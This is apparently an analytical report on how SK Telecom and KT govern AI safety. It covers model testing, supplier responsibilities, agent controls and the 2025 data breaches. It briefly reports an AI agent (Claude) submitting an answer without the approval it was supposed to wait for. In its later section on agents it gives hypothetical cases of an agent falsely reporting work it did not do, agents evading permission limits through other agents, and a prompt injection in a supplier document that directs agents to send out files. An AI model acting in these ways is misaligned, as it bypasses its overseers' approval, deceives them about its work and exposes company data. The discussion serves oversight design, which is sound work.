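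An academic study gives some reason to want such a test. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models by asking them questions about six countries and trying to break their safety training. It concluded that developers of national models had often neglected even basic safety standards, and suggested that the promise of a model that understands local culture can draw attention away from safety.

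Naver's HyperCLOVA X scored 71.7% on questions about Korea, below the 87.6% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chae and colleagues also point out that a developer may describe safety measures for one version without showing that they carry over to the next, so testing should continue after release.

Their two Korean models were HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE, so the results cannot be applied to A.X K1. The A.X K1 report does fit the pattern they describe, because it has a category of tests for Korean and none for safety. However, it also left out the safety training that SK Telecom disclosed later.

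The clearest outside safety figures for an SK Telecom model are the KSAFE-MM results for A.X-4.0-VL-Light, a small image-reading model. It is very different from A.X K1, but its poor results are a reason for SK Telecom to publish a comparable test of its larger models.

### Does a model like A.X K1 need a frontier review?

If someone at SK Telecom had proposed in December 2025 to delay A.X K1 to test it for dangerous capabilities, managers would have had good reasons to refuse. The model was far below the legal threshold, the state's deadline was close, and the staff who could run such tests were probably the same people trying to finish the model.

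SK Telecom could also have pointed to DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model of similar strength that anyone could already download. In the company's own comparison, A.X K1 beat it on 13 of 23 benchmarks and lost on the other ten. A.X K1's size also makes misuse harder. The somewhat larger A.X K2 needs at least 800 GiB of graphics memory, or twelve or more chips with 80 GB each. Few people have that at home, although a determined group could rent it.

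Much of this argument is right, but it depends on A.X K1 being no more dangerous than models already in circulation. A.X K1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are about equal on average, but they differ widely on some tests. A.X K1 scored 64.7% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 41.5%. A.X K1 was far behind on tests with long documents. A lead in hacking or biology would matter for frontier risk even if the model were worse at everything else.

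Computing power does not settle the matter either, because by the rule of thumb SK Telecom used nearly a fifth less to pre-train A.X K2 than A.X K1. The scores below, in percent, show how much better A.X K2 is than A.X K1 and how much the results for A.X K1 changed between the two technical reports.

| Benchmark | A.X K1, January report | A.X K1, August report | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.0 | 76.4 | 85.6 |
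| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 8.6 | 8.3 | 27.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 32.4 | 24.1 | 41.0 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 36.0 | 26.0 | 66.0 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 58.1 | 86.0 | 98.0 |

Better data and training methods probably explain most of the improvement in A.X K2. A legal threshold based on computing power does not measure such progress. Legislators still have a reason to use one, because they need a number that a company can calculate before it trains a model. SK Telecom can test the finished model, so it does not have to rely only on such a number.

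The two columns for A.X K1 show that its score on τ²-Bench Telecom rose from 58.1% in January to 86.0% in August. The later figure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and the difference may be due to a different test set-up or an updated version of the model. If SK Telecom had set a danger limit of 70% for a skill like this, the model would have passed in January and failed in August. A developer that wants to show that a model is below a limit should therefore test it in several set-ups and leave a margin for any ability the tests missed.

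Testing is also much more useful before release than after it, because SK Telecom can't control copies that others have already downloaded. PromptLayer's *A.X-K1* lists about 29,000 downloads of the model, though some are probably repeated downloads by the same users or automatic systems.

SK Telecom could run a proportionate test of the argument's premise by giving A.X K1 and the strongest model already available for download the same set of, say, 100 practice hacking tasks, with refusals trained out of both. If A.X K1 solved 20 and the other model solved 35, SK Telecom would have good grounds to release it without a longer study. If the scores were reversed, the company would have to look more closely before uploading anything. It could do the same with biology questions that experts have chosen for their relevance to weapons.

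SK Telecom would need to repeat the comparison for each large model. Its plans for biotechnology, which Money Today (2026) reported in July, make this more urgent. As its models improve at useful work in biology, the company can rely less on the argument that they generally trail the leading models.

One clear advantage of open release is that researchers at a university or the AI Safety Institute can test A.X K1 or A.X K2 without SK Telecom's permission. They can remove the safety training to see what an attacker would get, and they could find out whether the models add to the danger even if SK Telecom never publishes its own tests.

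## Who reviews models supplied by partners

KT has launched a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it developed with Microsoft, and SK Telecom has worked with Anthropic on a telecom version of Claude. The companies have been fairly open about the money and technology behind these partnerships but have disclosed much less about who tests the resulting models for harm. There is no clear public evidence that either operator's AI reviewers had a say in the deals.

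### KT and Microsoft

KT and Microsoft formed a strategic partnership in June 2024 and announced further plans that September. The deal involves investing 2.4 trillion won ($1.8 billion) over five years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KT, Microsoft to develop a Korean ChatGPT by 2025* (2024). KT planned to offer a Korean version of GPT-4o by the second quarter of 2025, along with industry-specific services using Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model. By October 2024, KT had begun training GPT-4o on Korean textbooks, encyclopedias and news articles (The Korea Times, 2024).

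Under what KT called a two-track strategy, it would keep developing Mi:dm and, as its chief AI officer said in *KT upgrades Korean LLM, eyes sovereign AI lead*, work with Microsoft where it lacked capabilities of its own.

The custom model, SOTA K, came out on 29 September 2025, about three months late. KT reported that it beat the original GPT-4o on KT's own tests of Korean language, reasoning, culture and specialist knowledge. An insurer had tried it for summarising policy terms, and Yonsei Medical Center for explaining medical information to patients. KT named "safe and responsible AI" as one of four ideas behind the model, but The Asia Business Daily's *KT and MS Launch 'SOTA K', an AI Model Tailored for Korea* reports no safety score.

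Microsoft also provides the technology for KT's Secure Public Cloud. KT promises to keep customers' data in South Korea, encrypt it at every stage and prevent even the cloud's operators from reaching customers' resources. These protections are useful for a bank or a ministry, but they could make misuse of a model harder to notice, because an operator that cannot read prompts may not see that a customer is asking for attack code. If KT runs language models in this cloud, somebody has to watch for misuse without breaking the promise of secrecy.

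The partnership was still active in August 2026, when KT signed an agreement with Microsoft Korea and the agricultural group NongHyup to use AI in retail (박, 2026, *KT·농협경제지주·한국MS, 유통 AX 혁신 맞손*). It is less clear whether KT still sells SOTA K, since GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

### SK Telecom, Anthropic and the telecom alliance

SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in August 2023, on top of an earlier investment by its venture-capital arm. Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023) also describes a joint project to adapt Claude for customer service, marketing, sales and consumer applications. Anthropic would do the fine-tuning and use feedback from SK Telecom's experts on Claude's answers in further training. Anthropic wrote that it hoped to build "safer, more reliable AI technology" with SK Telecom, but did not say which company would test the finished model.

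Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan was to oversee the work, and SK Telecom planned to share the model with the Global Telco AI Alliance, according to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom to develop telco-optimised LLM with AI partner Anthropic*. SK Telecom formed the alliance with Deutsche Telekom, e& and Singtel, and SoftBank joined later. Sharing one model would save each operator the cost of developing its own, but it would also expose all of them to any flaw in the model.

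In a white paper on large AI models in telecommunications, Mokh, De Domenico and colleagues (2025) call data governance and accountability crucial for trustworthy operation. However, Anthropic's announcement lists no safeguards for the telecom model.

An operator that received the model could add its own safeguards without access to the weights. It could filter harmful messages, write standing instructions that limit the model to the caller's own account, and repeat its red teaming after each fix, since fixing one weakness can create another. These safeguards would suit a customer-service assistant well. None of them would measure how much the underlying Claude model knows about biological weapons, so the operators would depend on Anthropic for that.

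The status of the alliance's model in late 2026 is unclear, but SK Telecom still uses Claude in staff training. 조, a reporter for the Korean news service Newspim, tried one of the exercises on 30 October 2026 and watched Claude read several documents and submit the answer without waiting for approval.

SK Telecom's investment in Anthropic gives it a financial interest in Claude's success. Anthropic has since raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, so even a small stake would be worth a great deal. If SK Telecom still holds its shares, its reviewers are judging a product made by a company their employer partly owns. A critical review from SK Telecom would hardly change Anthropic's value, but it might be awkward to publish.

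### Which company can test what

The two partnerships involve several kinds of testing, and no single company is in the best position to do all of it.

| What to test | Who is best placed | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of the base model | OpenAI for GPT-4o, Anthropic for Claude | Both developers publish frontier safety frameworks |
| The fine-tuned model | The company that trained it, and the operator | KT requires a safety evaluation of every model; SK Telecom's experts gave feedback on Claude's answers |
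| Data added by the operator | The operator | KT collected Korean data for SOTA K |
| Prompts and filters | The operator, with the cloud provider | KT uses content filters |
| Use by customers | The operator, with the cloud provider | Both operators describe checks after launch |

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the model's risk as low for cybersecurity, biological and similar threats, and autonomous action, and as medium for persuasion. Responsibility for reviewing the fine-tuned model is harder to assign because accounts differ on who trained it. The Korea Times described KT as training GPT-4o, while the launch report described KT as supplying data and improving the model with Microsoft. According to TelecomTV's *KT Corporation and Microsoft take ‘giant step’ to accelerate AI innovation*, the collaboration used GPT-4o through Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's cloud service for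 OpenAI's models. With three companies involved, each could easily assume that another had tested the final version.

KT's general rules partly address who reviews partners' models. Bae, KT's CRAIO, told GSMA that all partners who help develop or run an AI model or service must sign a pledge, as part of their contract, to follow KT's responsible-AI principles and guidelines. KT also checks that outside open-source models meet its standards before integrating them. These are the clearest supplier duties either operator has described.

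A small contractor will probably sign whatever KT asks it to sign, but Microsoft has much more bargaining power. In *KT 이사회, “MS 계약 불공정해” 경영진에 수정 권고*, 고 cites a KT source who said the partnership contract appeared to use Microsoft's standard form. The source also described objections to clauses that required KT to meet Microsoft's specifications and let Microsoft decide some matters under its own internal policies. It is not known whether Microsoft signed KT's pledge. If it did, KT would also need to know which document takes precedence when the two companies' policies conflict.

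### Relying on the supplier's tests

Telecom operators have good reason to leave testing for dangerous capabilities to the supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic can test versions of their models that have not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, with help from specialists in biology and cybersecurity. An operator would have to bring together similar specialists for a few tests a year, and it would usually have less access to the model. Training GPT-4o on Korean honorifics and insurance terms is also very unlikely to teach it how to make a nerve agent. KT could reasonably accept OpenAI's findings about the base model if they covered the version KT was using and Microsoft told KT about any replacement.

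The supplier's tests are much less informative about whether a fine-tuned model will refuse harmful requests, because fine-tuning can make a model more likely to help with them even when it adds no dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 questions about telecom networks, each with a helpful answer. Because none of the examples is a refusal, the model may become more likely to explain how to intercept someone else's calls.

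Expert feedback could have a similar effect. If SK Telecom's staff rate explanations of how to move a phone number to a new SIM card, they will prefer the complete and accurate ones, which a fraudster trying to take over a customer's number would also prefer.

*SafeCOMM* (2025) examines this loss of safety in fine-tuned telecom models. It uses two general sets of harmful prompts and TeleHarm, a set of 125 prompts that telecom experts selected. TeleHarm covers radio equipment, access and authentication, the core network, operators' support systems, and privacy and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). A judge model marked the answers as safe or unsafe.

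KT could run a test like this before and after fine-tuning. If GPT-4o gave 5 unsafe answers out of 125 and SOTA K gave 20, the share of unsafe answers would have risen from 4% to 16%. KT would then have a good reason to delay the launch, even though OpenAI's findings about weapons knowledge still held. The test would need Korean prompts and preferably a different judge, since the researchers used Llama Guard 3, which did much worse than KT's own SafetyGuard filter in KT's tests.

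The operator also has to test the model with the systems it connects to. *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that attackers may use prompts to extract internal configuration data, network layouts or customer records. OpenAI cannot check whether SOTA K would reveal a KT customer's records, because it does not know how KT has connected the model to them.

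KT's documentation shows that ordinary mistakes need local checking too. KT's *SOTA K Prompt Guide* (2025) presents 30 uses of the model, including interpreting prescriptions and analysing medical records, and describes them as the result of repeated testing. In one example, SOTA K drafts a police complaint for someone who lost 850,000 won to a dishonest online seller. The draft gives the right amount in figures, but the Korean words beside them mean 8.5 million won. The error reached the published guide even though KT had listed accuracy among the criteria for judging the answers.

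The division of labour therefore makes sense only if the operator does its share. KT needs to test refusals in Korean, the model's connections to KT's systems and the uses it recommends, but it does not need to repeat OpenAI's tests for weapons knowledge. Its own tests would take much less work than a capability study, and the RAIC already has most of the tools.

### Open models without a partner

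The supplier has even less control when an operator runs an open model on its own computers. KT does this for customers of OpenRouter, a platform where it offers seven models. Kim reported that the seven models handled 60 million requests in one month, and that KT processed about 16% to 20% of OpenRouter's tokens for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Google does not control the filters on KT's servers, even if it tested Gemma thoroughly before releasing it.

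A review limited to Mi:dm would miss the other six models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. KT's rule on open-source models should cover Kimi K3, but Bae spoke of models that KT integrates, and KT might not count a model as integrated if it only hosts it for other developers.

KT's testers can examine other companies' models, as they did for the KSAFE-MM benchmark. But that was a research project, and there is no sign that KT used the results to decide which models to sell.

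SK Telecom went further by building its own product on an outside model. It released A.X 4.0 in July 2025 after training Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on large Korean datasets, according to SK Telecom's *A.X 4.0 Light* (2025). SK Telecom had no partnership contract for the model, so no supplier had promised to test the changed version.

A related model, A.X-4.0-VL-Light, performed poorly on KSAFE-MM, but this does not prove that SK Telecom's training weakened the safety behaviour of the model it started from. The company could find out by running the same prompts on both models.

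### Did the AI reviewers have a say?

SK Telecom's AI governance team cannot have reviewed the original Anthropic deal, because the company set up its first AI governance task force five months after announcing the investment. The governance team could have reviewed later uses of Claude, but SK Telecom has not described such a review. Developers who build a service on Claude would presumably have to register it on the AI Governance Portal, as they would a service built on A.X.

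KT's centre had a better opportunity because it opened two months before the first agreement with Microsoft. KT wrote in October 2024 that the two companies were sharing knowledge and best practice on responsible AI, and its next ESG report listed setting policies and developing technology with global companies among its responsible-AI activities. The small centre could have learned a great deal from this exchange. However, the exchange does not show that the centre advised on the contract, and it might make the centre more reluctant to criticise a Microsoft product.

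The RAIC probably reviewed SOTA K before launch, since KT's pre-launch checks were meant to cover every model by then. But in the same month, KT published safety results for Mi:dm, including how often attacks succeeded, and gave no figures for SOTA K. A hospital considering SOTA K therefore could not look up its attack success rate.

KT's board examined the Microsoft contract. According to 고, an internal task force and an outside law firm studied it in 2025 and found wording that favoured Microsoft because it set firm duties for KT but only vague ones for Microsoft. The board advised management to change the wording, but Kim Young-shub, then chief executive, did not seek another term and the contract stayed as it was. The objections 고 describes were commercial, and the article does not mention the RAIC.

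Parliament has also had trouble learning what KT agreed to. On 23 October 2026, the lawmaker Lee Hoon-ki told a parliamentary audit that KT had committed about 1.365 trillion won to Microsoft. *KT-MS 클라우드 전환 사업 우려* (서, 2026) reports that KT had refused to provide yearly figures or its actual spending and withheld the results of the joint business as a trade secret. Lee asked whether KT could recover its data or move it to another cloud when the contract ends. The science minister replied that a government survey might be needed to check the risks to personal data and data sovereignty.

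Those are fair questions about data, but a large spending commitment also matters for model safety. If KT would still owe Microsoft the money after withdrawing a model, its managers would have less reason to withdraw it. KT could keep its prices secret and still disclose which company must test a customised model, who sees the results, and whether KT can stop offering the model without paying a penalty.

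## How SK Telecom and KT control AI agents in use

SK Telecom gives each approved AI agent an employee number and a human supervisor, limits the data it can reach, records its work and can shut it down. KT has proposed trust standards for agents at a UN event but has not announced comparable rules for its own. Press coverage of the two companies mentions no specific control for an agent that gets around its limits or falsely reports what it did.

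An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, using data and tools, instead of only answering questions. It chooses many of its steps after launch, so reviewers can learn less about it beforehand than about a chatbot. In SK Telecom's training exercise, Claude submitted an answer without waiting for approval. 조 then pointed out that a wrong decision in real work could take effect just as quickly.

SK Telecom published its first AI Governance Report on 26 October 2026. According to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom publishes first AI governance report*, it includes guidelines for agents that make decisions and carry out tasks on their own. The company applies consistent standards to its internal agents during development, testing, operation and retirement, according to 박.

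### From 7,000 agents to 1,500

In March 2026 SK Telecom set a goal of one AI agent for every employee. Staff who can't write code can build an agent by describing it in ordinary language or combining ready-made modules, according to 경향신문's *“전 구성원 1인 1 AI 에이전트”···체질 개선 속도내는 SK텔레콤*. That month the company said it had more than 2,000 agents at work. The number reached 7,000 at one point, but SK Telecom has since cut it to about 1,500.

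Kim In-soo, a team leader on the AI Board, which manages SK Telecom's AI projects, told 조 and other reporters that the company decided which agents to keep by whether they did enough good to justify the cost of their tokens. Cutting the number of agents from 7,000 to 1,500 also helps safety, because people can supervise a smaller number more easily. But the test can count against an agent that checks its results carefully, because each extra check uses more tokens.

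Most of the agents that SK Telecom has described do office work. One gathers weekly reports, and another checks computer code for security flaws, which saves about 3,000 hours a year. In May the company began an internal trial of a more independent agent, A. Biz Cowork, which plans its own steps, writes code and checks the result. 머니투데이's *SKT, 답변 넘어 '일 배우는' AI 에이전트 도입…AX 가속화 나선다* (2026) gives the example of a member of the legal staff who teaches the agent once how to review a contract, after which it applies the same criteria to every new one. If that person leaves out penalty clauses, the agent may miss them in every contract.

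SK Telecom plans to extend its A. Biz agent platform to 25 SK Group companies by the end of 2026. That would bring it to about 80,000 employees, according to de Looper in *SK Telecom's plan to give every worker an AI agent*. Controls that work for 1,500 agents in one company may not work for a much larger number across 25 companies.

### Screening, supervisors and limits

The controls in press accounts fit the four stages roughly as follows.

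| Stage | Control | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Privacy protection from the planning stage | Whoever builds the agent, under the chief privacy officer's rules |
| Testing | Screening before the agent gets a number | Reviewers, not named |
| Operation | Limits on tasks and data; activity logs; evaluation | An employee, team leader or executive; a committee of AI experts |
| Retirement | Shutdown, partly on the basis of the evaluation | Not named |

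조 writes that a new agent gets its number only after it passes a review, but the article does not give the criteria or identify the reviewers. It is also unclear whether an agent can run without a number. Many agents probably begin as one employee's personal tool. If such a tool can open company files before the review, the review comes too late to protect those files.

Internal agents may also have to go through the AI Governance Portal, but it is unclear from press accounts whether office agents are among the AI services the portal covers.

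SK Telecom announced the employee numbers in June 2026. It said it would manage agents through procedures similar to those for people, "from hiring to termination", as quoted in TelecomTV's *SK Telecom is building an agentic AI workforce*. The company can use the number to connect each agent to its permissions, its records and a responsible person. Unlike an employee, however, an agent can have its underlying model replaced overnight and may then behave very differently under the same number. SK Telecom records which model each agent uses, so it could require a new screening after every model change, but press accounts mention no such rule.

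The rule on supervisors is one of the better parts of SK Telecom's system. An employee manages an agent that helps only with that employee's work. A team leader or executive supervises any agent that affects several units or is highly autonomous. SK Telecom assigns responsibility partly by what an agent can do. This is closer to the approach of a frontier safety framework than the portal's questions about intended use are.

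De Looper asked in June whether the human manager, the team that built the controls or the model's supplier would answer for an agent's costly mistake. Under the supervisor rule, there is at least someone to ask. But a supervisor can't check everything. A team leader with 20 agents that each take 50 actions a day would have 1,000 to read, so the leader would depend on alerts and samples.

SK Telecom also decides which tasks each agent may perform and which data it may use. For example, De Looper says a marketing agent should not be able to read what a network-operations agent reads. The company uses a "zero trust" system, which keeps checking the identity of people and agents instead of trusting those already inside the network.

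Another safeguard, the Zero Exposure Zone, replaces personal or confidential information with other values before sending text to an AI model. If a customer's complaint contains her name and phone number, the model receives substitutes and the originals stay inside the company. SK Telecom already uses this in its main agents and handles confidential material with its own A.X model. This protects well against leaks but does not limit what an agent does, so an agent could still cancel a customer's contract by mistake.

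In June, SK Telecom said it was still creating regulations on agents' data and security access, three months after it had reported more than 2,000 agents in use. A task force that reports directly to the chief executive now organises access rights and security, and is also responsible for removing the barriers that keep staff and their agents from company data. Kim said the company had to open up its data and systems for the AI strategy to work, and agents do need access to be useful. But because the task force has to judge its own success partly by how much access it grants, somebody outside it should approve the riskiest permissions.

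### Records and shutdown

Once an agent is at work, a system called Agent OS records its tasks, the models it uses and the resources it consumes. According to De Looper, SK Telecom also logs and audits agents' actions as it would a staff account's. The company can use these records to trace a mistake or find an agent that costs too much.

For safety, the records would also need to include failed attempts. Suppose an agent that prepares sales figures tries to open the payroll database 40 times in one night and is blocked each time. Reports on leaks and costs would show nothing wrong, because no data leaked and the agent cost little, but a security team would want to know why it kept trying. SK Telecom may record such attempts, but press accounts contain nothing about them or about who reads the logs.

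SK Telecom evaluates agents' work to decide whether to improve or stop them. The fall from 7,000 agents to 1,500 suggests that the company does remove agents. Kim's explanation concerned cost, however. It is not clear whether SK Telecom also cancelled the removed agents' access rights, and an unused agent with a working password is still a security problem.

An emergency stop has to happen faster than a planned retirement. If an agent starts sending wrong bills at night, somebody has to be able to stop it within minutes, without waiting for a committee to assess its performance, and cancel any jobs it has already scheduled. De Looper noted in June that SK Telecom had not publicly explained how it would retire agents. The October report adds standards for retiring agents, but the press accounts do not describe an emergency stop.

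SK Telecom's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has also covered its management of internal agents since October 2026. An auditor could check whether agents have named supervisors and whether staff follow the written rules. But SK Telecom announced the employee-number scheme only in June, so the auditor had at most about four months of records. The next audit should provide better evidence, especially if it includes agents that SK Telecom has shut down.

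### What the evaluation committee rewards

A committee of AI experts judges how well each agent works. According to 조, the committee considers whether the agent finished its task without further human intervention and met goals set in advance. The article mentions no criterion for safety. SK Telecom could include accuracy or staying within limits among the goals, but it would have to do so for each agent.

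It is reasonable to measure completion, because an agent that needs help at every step saves nobody any time. The trouble is that a request for help can also be the right decision. Consider two invented agents that each handle 100 customer refunds:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds completed without help | 100 | 88 |
| Refunds passed to a person | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong refunds | 6 | 0 |
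| Score for completion without help | 100% | 88% |

Most customers would prefer agent B. If a committee counted only completion and stopped the lower-scoring agent, SK Telecom would keep agent A, which made six mistakes. The problem could grow with each round, because staff would learn to build agents that do not ask.

조 reports that SK Telecom's agents gave correct answers only about 40% of the time before the company labelled its internal data with the meaning of each item. The rate has since risen a great deal, but the article gives no new figure.

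In the Governance Report, SK Telecom also says it is considering linking agents' results to executives' evaluations and pay, and to awards for staff. It calls this a short-term task but has set no date. It has not said publicly which executive would get credit for an agent or how much the results would count. A company official said there was no immediate plan to tie agents' results to individual employees' pay.

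The proposal could create a conflict of interest for the executives who supervise the most autonomous agents. Their job is to step in when something looks wrong, but if their pay rises with the number of tasks agents complete without intervention, they have a reason to wait. An executive might let an agent finish a doubtful batch of refunds because stopping it would lower the quarter's score.

The same link could improve safety if SK Telecom changed the formula. Executives would take more interest in an agent's permissions if a serious incident reduced their pay. SK Telecom could count an agent's justified request for help as a success and withhold any reward for an agent that broke its limits. The Red Team, which has no reason to share in the bonus, could decide whether a request was justified.

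### KT's proposals for trustworthy agents

KT's public position on agents is more general. In its April 2026 statement on responsible AI, KT referred to agents that understand goals, make their own judgments and carry out tasks. DigitalToday's report on the statement doesn't mention any rules specifically for agents.

On 7 July 2026, KT proposed three requirements for trust in AI agents, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Discusses Standards for Responsible AI at UN Event*. It made the proposal in Geneva at the AI for Good summit, hosted by the UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU. Of the three requirements, "identity" establishes whose agent it is, "consent" defines how far its authority goes, and "verifiability" means someone can prove what took place. KT argued for open standards that work across companies and borders rather than a closed system tied to one platform.

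Under these requirements, for example, a customer could allow her agent to book a restaurant table and pay a deposit of up to 50,000 won. The restaurant's system would check that the agent belongs to her and that the deposit is within her limit. Both sides would keep a record, so if the agent paid 500,000 won, she could prove that she never agreed to that amount.

SK Telecom has proposed a more specific mechanism for the same problem. At a GSMA meeting in Seoul in September 2026, it suggested that agents should ask for approval through RCS, a newer form of text messaging, before they make a booking or payment, according to Newspim. The customer would see the 500,000 won payment before the money left her account. This is a good idea, but it seems inconsistent with SK Telecom's internal evaluation, which favours agents that finish without a person's help. The difference is partly justified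 because a payment is much harder to undo than a weekly report.

Both operators would also benefit commercially from their proposals. KT presented itself in Geneva as a possible supplier of the neutral trust infrastructure, and SK Telecom wants phone numbers to become a way of identifying agents. These interests help explain why the proposals concentrate on identity and payment. They don't make the proposals wrong, as operators already have long experience of checking who owns a number.

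KT does not appear to have turned its April statement or its July proposal into an internal rule for agents. It told a separate UN session on 7 July that it applies its existing policies and governance to services such as the AI agent in Genie TV, its television service. KT's compulsory review of every AI system before deployment should also cover agents. But KT has not announced that its own agents must meet the three requirements it proposed. It will need such a rule soon, because it plans to let its "AI for Everyone" service make bookings and purchases.

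### How close this comes to loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop or correct it in time. SK Telecom's permissions, records and shutdown procedure are necessary protections against this, and are probably the closest either operator's published work comes to addressing it. SK Telecom seems to have designed them mainly for agents that make mistakes, leak data or waste money.

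One gap is that an agent could deceive the company about its work. Suppose SK Telecom asks an agent to test 200 pieces of code, and it tests 120 but reports that all 200 passed. The evaluation committee would catch the false report only if it checked the work as well as the agent's summary. Such checks matter more with A. Biz Cowork because it checks its own results. SK Telecom could use a separate tool to repeat a random sample of the tests and compare the results with the agent's report.

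It is harder to detect when an agent evades its limits. An agent without access to customer records might get them by asking another agent that has access, or by running code through an employee's account. Each request might pass the permission checks of the system that receives it. A tester can look for this behaviour by giving an agent a task it can't finish within its permissions and leaving a forbidden shortcut open. A safe agent stops and asks for help. SK Telecom's AI Sandbox, where one person works with several agents, would be a good place for such a test. De Looper describes the sandbox as a place to try out governance rules and task boundaries, though SK Telecom's own account focuses on productivity.

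The controls also deal with agents mostly one at a time, but a serious incident could involve many of them. SK Telecom's A. Biz runs on A.X K2, so agents in different departments may share the same weakness. An attacker could hide an instruction in a supplier's document that tells any agent reading it to send its recent files to an outside address. If 300 agents with different supervisors read the document, each supervisor might see only one odd message, and nobody would recognize the messages as part of the same attack.

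Agent OS could help here, because it keeps records on all the agents. SK Telecom would need someone who watches for patterns across the whole system and has the authority to stop every agent that uses a particular model. It could practise by stopping all 1,500 of its own agents, measuring how long that takes, and checking that none of them can still access company data. This would be much more useful before A. Biz reaches the other companies in the group.

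## Law, data breaches and outside recognition as reasons for AI governance

SK Telecom and KT would have reasons to run AI governance bodies even if none of their models could cause severe harm. A new law regulates their AI services, hackers have stolen customer data from both, and a reputation for responsibility helps them sell AI to other companies. Privacy enforcement has put far more money at stake than the AI law, and is probably one reason SK Telecom's AI governance came under the chief privacy officer (CPO), although the company has not said so.

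### What the companies changed for the AI Basic Act

KT announced a stronger responsible-AI framework on 21 January 2026, the day before the AI Basic Act took effect. Most of the measures it listed were already in place, including the RAIC, the guardrail, the technical report and the compulsory ethics training, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT to Strengthen "Responsible AI" Framework Ahead of AI Basic Act Implementation*. The article describes no power, test or rule that began with the Act.

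This may only mean that KT had prepared early and had little left to change. But someone who read just the headline could easily think KT had tightened its reviews that week.

SK Telecom started its "Good AI" campaign on 22 January, the day the Act took effect. The company revised its portal procedures at the same time, but neither 박 nor ZDNet Korea explains how. The clearest organisational change in the announcement was that the CPO had taken on responsibility for AI governance the month before.

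Either company could have shown the Act's effect by saying how many of its services counted as high-impact AI and what it had changed in them.

SK Telecom set up its first task force and KT its centre about two years before the Act took effect, so the Act in its final form cannot be the original reason for these bodies. But both companies could see regulation coming. The Asia Business Daily reported in December 2024 that SK Telecom was building its management system partly in response to AI regulation. Bae, KT's CRAIO, told GSMA that KT was taking part in government discussions of the Act and "helping shape the regulatory landscape". A company with its own centre for responsible AI is more credible in those discussions.

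The government also encourages companies to regulate themselves. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* describes draft national principles that the science ministry presented in 2026, with safety as one of seven guiding principles. A ministry official said that further regulation would be unnecessary if people followed the principles properly. Companies that want to avoid new laws therefore have a reason to behave responsibly and to advertise that they do, though advertising costs less than behaving responsibly.

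Fear of fines under the AI Basic Act explains much less of the companies' AI governance, because the Act's maximum fine is only 30 million won. SK Telecom's fine for its 2025 data breach was about 4,500 times that amount, and KT's was about 1,800 times.

### The data breaches of 2025

In both breaches, hackers attacked the systems that connect phones to the mobile network. Neither breach involved an AI model. The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), investigated both.

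| | SK Telecom | KT |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose data leaked | 23,244,649 | 16,647 |
| Data taken | 25 types, including phone numbers, subscriber numbers and SIM authentication keys | Phone numbers, subscriber numbers and device numbers |
| Financial loss to customers | None, according to SK Telecom | About 240 million won, from 368 people |
| PIPC's rating | "Very serious", the highest of four | "Serious", the second highest |
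| Fine | 134.791 billion won | 53.979 billion won |

Hackers first entered SK Telecom's internal network in August 2021 and took the customer data on 18 April 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025), the PIPC found that the company had connected its internet-facing, management and core networks in a way that let an intruder move between them, and had let people read personal data on a central subscriber server without a password. In November 2016 it had also installed an operating system with a known flaw. A security patch for the flaw had come out the month before, but the company did not apply it until April 2025.

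SK Telecom also stored 26,144,363 SIM authentication keys without encryption. These keys let a phone prove its identity to the network, so a criminal who has one may be able to clone the SIM. SK Telecom knew that KT had been encrypting its keys since 2014 and LG Uplus since 2011.

The PIPC also said that SK Telecom had confirmed in February 2022 that hackers had reached the subscriber server, but had not checked properly for more malware. In July 2026 a PIPC official was less critical, saying that SK Telecom, unlike KT, had not known about a malware infection in 2022 and then failed to report it or act (안, 2026, *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억⋯"매출 산정·유출 규모 달라"*). The two statements are consistent only if SK Telecom knew about the intrusion in 2022 but not about the malware.

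KT's breach was smaller, but the thieves used it to steal money. They copied the credentials of a lost KT femtocell, a small base station that improves coverage indoors, and used them to connect their own devices to KT's network. Customers' phones then connected to these devices, so the thieves could intercept the codes that confirm mobile payments. The PIPC (2026) found that the unauthorised access had gone on for almost 11 months before complaints about fraudulent payments alerted KT. KT had made the femtocells' credentials valid for ten years and accepted connections from foreign internet addresses.

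KT's handling of a separate malware infection was worse. It learned in March 2024 that hackers had infected some of its servers, but did not report this or investigate whether data had leaked. In April 2025, during an official check prompted by another operator's breach, KT deleted the logs of ten servers. It later told the PIPC that it had no data on the infected machines. Digital forensics revealed the deletion, and KT then handed over other logs it had kept separately. The PIPC decided to file a criminal complaint against KT for obstructing its investigation. The 53.979 billion won fine covers only the femtocell breach, and the malware case was still open when the PIPC announced the fine on 30 July 2026.

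KT adopted its ASTRI principles, which include accountability and transparency, in the month it found the malware. Those principles apply to AI, and nothing in the PIPC's account suggests that the RAIC knew about the infected servers. But KT's promise to report AI risks honestly to management, customers and the public depends on the same company culture. Park has since replaced the executives who reported directly to the previous chief executive, so the episode may reflect KT in 2024 and 2025 more accurately than KT now.

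### SK Telecom's lawsuit and KT's security office

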